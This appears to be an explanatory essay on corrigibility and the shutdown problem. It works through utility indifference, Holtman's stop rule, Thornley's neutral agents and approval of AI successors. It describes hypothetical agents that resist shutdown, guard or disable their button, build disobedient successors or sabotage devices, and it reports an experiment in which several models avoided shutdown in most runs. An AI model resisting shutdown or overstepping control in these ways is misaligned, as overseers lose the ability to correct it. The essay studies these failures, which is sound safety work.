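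The same correction removes any reason to build obedient successors. Suppose the farm system can write a replacement that obeys the owners' shutdown command, or one that ignores it and brings in a slightly larger harvest.

| Replacement | U_N without a press | U_S after a press | Correction f | Total after a press |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obeys the command | 80 | 50 | 30 | 80 |
| Ignores the command | 80.1 | −1,000 | 1,080.1 | 80.1 |

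The correction cancels the loss of 1,050 points, so the system builds the disobedient replacement to gain 0.1. Soares and colleagues prove that an agent of this kind makes the same choice no matter how small the gain or how large the loss.

Until someone presses the button, the formula makes the agent act exactly as a pure U_N maximizer would, so it chooses the larger harvest. The requirement about successors therefore conflicts with the requirement about normal work, unless someone decides how much harvest to give up for an obedient successor. Letting the agent give up any amount would be dangerous, because it might then use a great deal of its resources repeatedly checking that it could still shut down.

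The formula also gives the agent a reason to arrange for its shutdown button to be pressed when things go badly. Suppose the agent gets 10 points if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails, and it can build a small arm that presses the button on tails. Heads is then the only case without a press, so the agent values building the arm at 10 points, compared with 5 for just watching the coin. A farm system of this kind might arrange to be shut down whenever hail ruined the wheat. Soares and colleagues concluded that none of the proposals they examined met all their requirements.

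### A stop rule worth keeping

Holtman argues that this failure comes partly from how Soares and colleagues model the agent. They place its utility function outside the world, where nothing can change it, so the agent never has to protect it. Holtman places the reward function inside the world, where the agent can lose it. His agent therefore has the usual reason to preserve the whole function, including the part that applies after a button press.

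His correction term is

$$f_c = V_N - V_S$$

where V_N is what an agent with the normal reward function would earn from the moment of the press, and V_S is what an agent with the intended stop rule would earn, each measured by its own function. This is the term that kept the agent in Holtman's car factory from lobbying to delay the button press.

With this term, successors are scored differently than under the earlier formula. Suppose V_N is 80 and V_S is 50. A successor that keeps the stop rule earns 50 after a press plus a correction of 30, for a total of 80. A successor with an altered stop rule might earn only 10, as measured by the original rule. Its correction is still 30, because V_S is what the intended rule would have earned, so its total is 40. Holtman proves that if there is any chance of a press and the options are otherwise equal, the agent will reject every change to the stop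 rule that would make its successor behave differently.

A successor may keep the rule but have no way to carry it out. With this term alone, the factory agent is indifferent between adding an assembly line that people can stop and one they can't. Holtman therefore adds a penalty of 10,000 points for any situation in which an agent following the stop rule could no longer reach a minimum score. The agent then builds the line that people can stop.

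The factory's stop rule doesn't cover systems that do only part of a job. It counts finished petrol cars, so it gives the agent no reason to avoid an unstoppable system that makes only petrol engines. Holtman expects advanced agents to want helpers they can redirect, because their own plans may change, and he assumes that this will usually be enough. But this motive gives control to the parent agent, not to the owners. If the farm system hands over to a replacement and then switches itself off, no parent is left to pass on the owners' command.

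Holtman's proof also assumes that the agent's best action never involves changing its reward function, which rules out the Bribal Cat, and that neither the rewards nor the physical world depend on which reward function the agent holds. Without the second assumption, the agent has a reason to build a device that would sabotage any agent holding only the stop rule. No such agent exists, but the device lowers V_S and so raises the correction. Holtman gives a more complicated correction term that avoids this.

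None of this protects the button if disabling it is easy or benefits the agent. Holtman suggests a control center that regularly sends the agent a signed permission to continue, where a missing permission counts as a press. To disable that button, the agent would have to break the encryption or steal the key.

He also points out that the stop rule could make an agent accept a new reward function instead of shutting down. The owners could then add the trout in August and keep everything the system had learned about their land.

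### Agents that are neutral about when they stop

The philosopher Elliott Thornley treats shutdown as a narrower problem. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) lists his conditions: the agent shuts down when someone presses a shutdown button, doesn't try to prevent or cause a press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently.

A theorem by Thornley shows why it is hard to design an agent that accepts correction. Suppose an agent can press its shutdown button, leave it alone or stop others from pressing it. Thornley assumes, among other things, that the agent has transitive preferences, plans by predicting its own later choices, and cares about interfering with the button only for the results. Such an agent will reliably prevent the press if it prefers what it expects to happen without one, and will press the button itself if it prefers what it expects to happen after one.

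*Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley 2025, last revised July 2026) therefore proposes removing that preference. The agent would have preferences only between courses of events that last equally long before shutdown. It could prefer a good three-season run to a bad one, but it would have no preference between any three-season run and any one-season run. Thornley proves that, under further conditions, such an agent maximizes expected utility while ignoring how likely shutdown is at each time.

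Suppose the farm system is equally likely to run for one season or three. It can tend the crops, or it can divert some effort to guarding the button, which raises the chance of three seasons to 99%.

| Plan | Harvest if it runs one season | Harvest if it runs three | Ordinary expected harvest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tend the crops | 50 | 150 | 100 |
| Guard the button | 45 | 145 | 144 |

An ordinary maximizer guards the button. Thornley's agent tends the crops, because guarding brings in less at either length.

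The training method penalizes an agent for repeatedly choosing the same length. In *Towards Shutdownable Agents via Stochastic Choice*, Thornley reports that simple agents in grid worlds learned to pursue their goals well at each length while choosing between lengths at random. Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) extend the method to other learning agents and to language models in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*.

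Thornley's three conditions don't mention successors, and what his agent would build depends on whose shutdown determines the length of the run. If only the farm system's own shutdown counts, an unstoppable helper that kept farming afterwards would raise the harvest in the one-season case, so the system would have a reason to build one. If the run ends only when the last successor stops, the system no longer has that reason. *Towards Shutdownable Agents* describes a neutral agent as one that never gives anything up to shift probability between lengths. Such an agent wouldn't give anything up to make its successors unstoppable or to make them stoppable.

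Thorstad doubts that the underlying problem is as hard as these arguments suggest. An agent may have several goals, and some of them, such as respect for what people want, could outweigh its interest in staying switched on. His dog wants to eat disgusting things but drops them when asked. An agent might likewise prefer to keep working, but prefer to stop if asked.

Thorstad also examines an experiment in which Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave 13 models a list of math problems and warned them partway through that requesting another problem would shut them down. OpenAI's o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4 avoided shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs. An instruction to comply reduced the rate to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Other researchers eliminated the behavior in three leading models by explaining how to shut down. Thorstad concludes that one study of a harmless task is weak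 evidence of how models would respond to shutdown when the stakes are catastrophic. *ShutdownMod* (2026) could broaden the evidence, since its method is intended to turn any record of an agent's actions into a shutdown evaluation.

Even if a model is willing to stop, its choice of successor would still be untested, because the successor it builds may not share that willingness, just as it may not share the model's refusal to lie.

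### Trusting the people who make corrections

Demski and colleagues describe corrigibility as an AI system's trust in people, and by trust they mean having no wish to interfere. A corrigible system would not want to prevent, encourage or otherwise manipulate the actions of someone trying to change it.

They don't prove a theorem of this kind, but their definitions suggest what one would have to show. The system must expect to do at least as well by leaving people alone as by interfering:

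$$\mathbb{E}_p(u \mid \text{interfere}) \le \mathbb{E}_p(u \mid \text{let people decide})$$

It must also have no wish to build a successor without this property. Let C be the set of successors that satisfy the inequality and build only successors that do the same. Then

$$\max_{s \notin C}\ \mathbb{E}_p(u \mid \text{build } s) \le \max_{s \in C}\ \mathbb{E}_p(u \mid \text{build } s)$$

Utility indifference meets the first requirement in simple cases but fails the second, as the disobedient replacement shows.

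The existing theorems about trust between versions of one agent don't easily extend to trust in people, because people may not share the system's utility function and nobody can write down how they decide. The system would need another reason to let people act.

One possible reason is that it expects their corrections to be good. Suppose a good plan is worth 50, a bad one costs 100, and stopping is worth nothing. The owners would stop 95% of bad plans and, by mistake, 20% of good ones. If b is the probability that the current plan is bad, leaving the button alone is worth

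$$0.8 \times 50\,(1-b) - 0.05 \times 100\,b = 40 - 45b$$

and disabling it is worth 50 − 150b. The system leaves the button alone only if b is above about 0.095. Once it is more than about 90% sure of its plan, it disables the button.

A more capable successor will often be surer of its plans, so this kind of trust may disappear just as correction becomes harder to impose. The successor's confidence could be the result of better knowledge, but a faulty learning procedure could also produce it. A useful theorem would have to cover the case of faulty learning, in which the system sees no reason to expect correction to help.

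### Human approval at each handover

People could also insist on approving each successor. In a proposal called "do what I mean and check", an AI system follows instructions and consults its creators before doing anything important, such as aligning its replacement. The proposer regards every succession as a new alignment problem and wouldn't trust a system of roughly human ability to solve it alone. He argues that small changes in other values would matter less if each successor still wanted to follow the same person's instructions.

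A critic in the same discussion replied that nobody solves alignment once and for all, because each successor is smarter than the last and poses a different, harder problem. The critic added that some drift occurs at every step. The proposer agreed but expected the drift to stay within tolerable limits. Neither had figures for how much drift to expect or how much people could tolerate.

Even rare failures would accumulate. If each succession has a 1% chance of producing a system that no longer accepts correction, the chance that the whole line still accepts it after n successions is

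$$0.99^n$$

which falls to one half after 69. If reviewers catch and repair nine failures in ten, the chance after 69 successions is about 93%, and it takes 693 to reach one half. This assumes that reviewers stay equally good at spotting failures, which becomes less likely as successors become harder to understand.

According to Pu and colleagues, reviewers need to see what each update changed and why the process accepted it. People must also be able to trace and undo changes across many successors. A system that can revise how it improves itself may alter the procedures for auditing and restoring earlier versions, so each such revision calls for a new check of the safeguards.

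What reviewers check matters as much as how carefully they check it. In March the owners would approve a successor that ignored the trout, because they haven't thought about trout either. Reviewing its values therefore wouldn't reveal the omission, but testing whether it would still accept a new goal in August would reveal the fault that makes the omission permanent.

The same point applies to models that help train other models, as Anthropic says its own already do. Rules for such a model would have to cover what it builds as well as how it behaves. They could require it to give the new model only the traits people asked for, not its own preferences, and to keep its work readable. Even then, the new model's training data might carry traits that neither the model doing the training nor its reviewers noticed.

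### Whose corrections count

A corrigible line of successors is only as good as the people who correct it. If the owners decide in August that they don't care about the trout after all, the system will accept that correction. It would also accept corrections from a thief who gained control of the button, whereas a system with fixed, good values might refuse.

Holtman asks who may press the stop button. Behavior that harms the public may be very profitable for the agent's owners, so they may be slow to stop it. Emergency services might need to act without consulting the owners, who would naturally object. He replies that societies already manage such conflicts of interest, and that owners also benefit from a button that limits their liability. He concedes that an AI system's harmful behavior may be unfamiliar, so that people take longer to recognize it and agree to stop it, though a corrigible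 agent has no motive to prolong that delay.

Correctability can also make a system less useful. Holtman's agent invests as though nobody will ever press the button, and in one simulation it spends the last step before the press on an improvement it never uses. Thorstad argues more generally that proposed solutions to the shutdown problem greatly reduce performance, and that developers should first establish how much AI systems resist shutdown. His argument is strongest for systems whose mistakes people could easily reverse. When a system is about to choose its successor, developers have to weigh the lost performance against the chance of making an early mistake permanent.

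The strongest reason to accept the overseers' errors is that they can reverse a bad correction as long as the system still accepts new ones. A mistaken order to spray might kill one season's trout on the farm, while a successor permanently fixed on harvests would spray every year. But this argument holds only if the harm is reversible and the overseers eventually notice it. The neighbors downstream have little protection if the system accepts corrections only from the owners.
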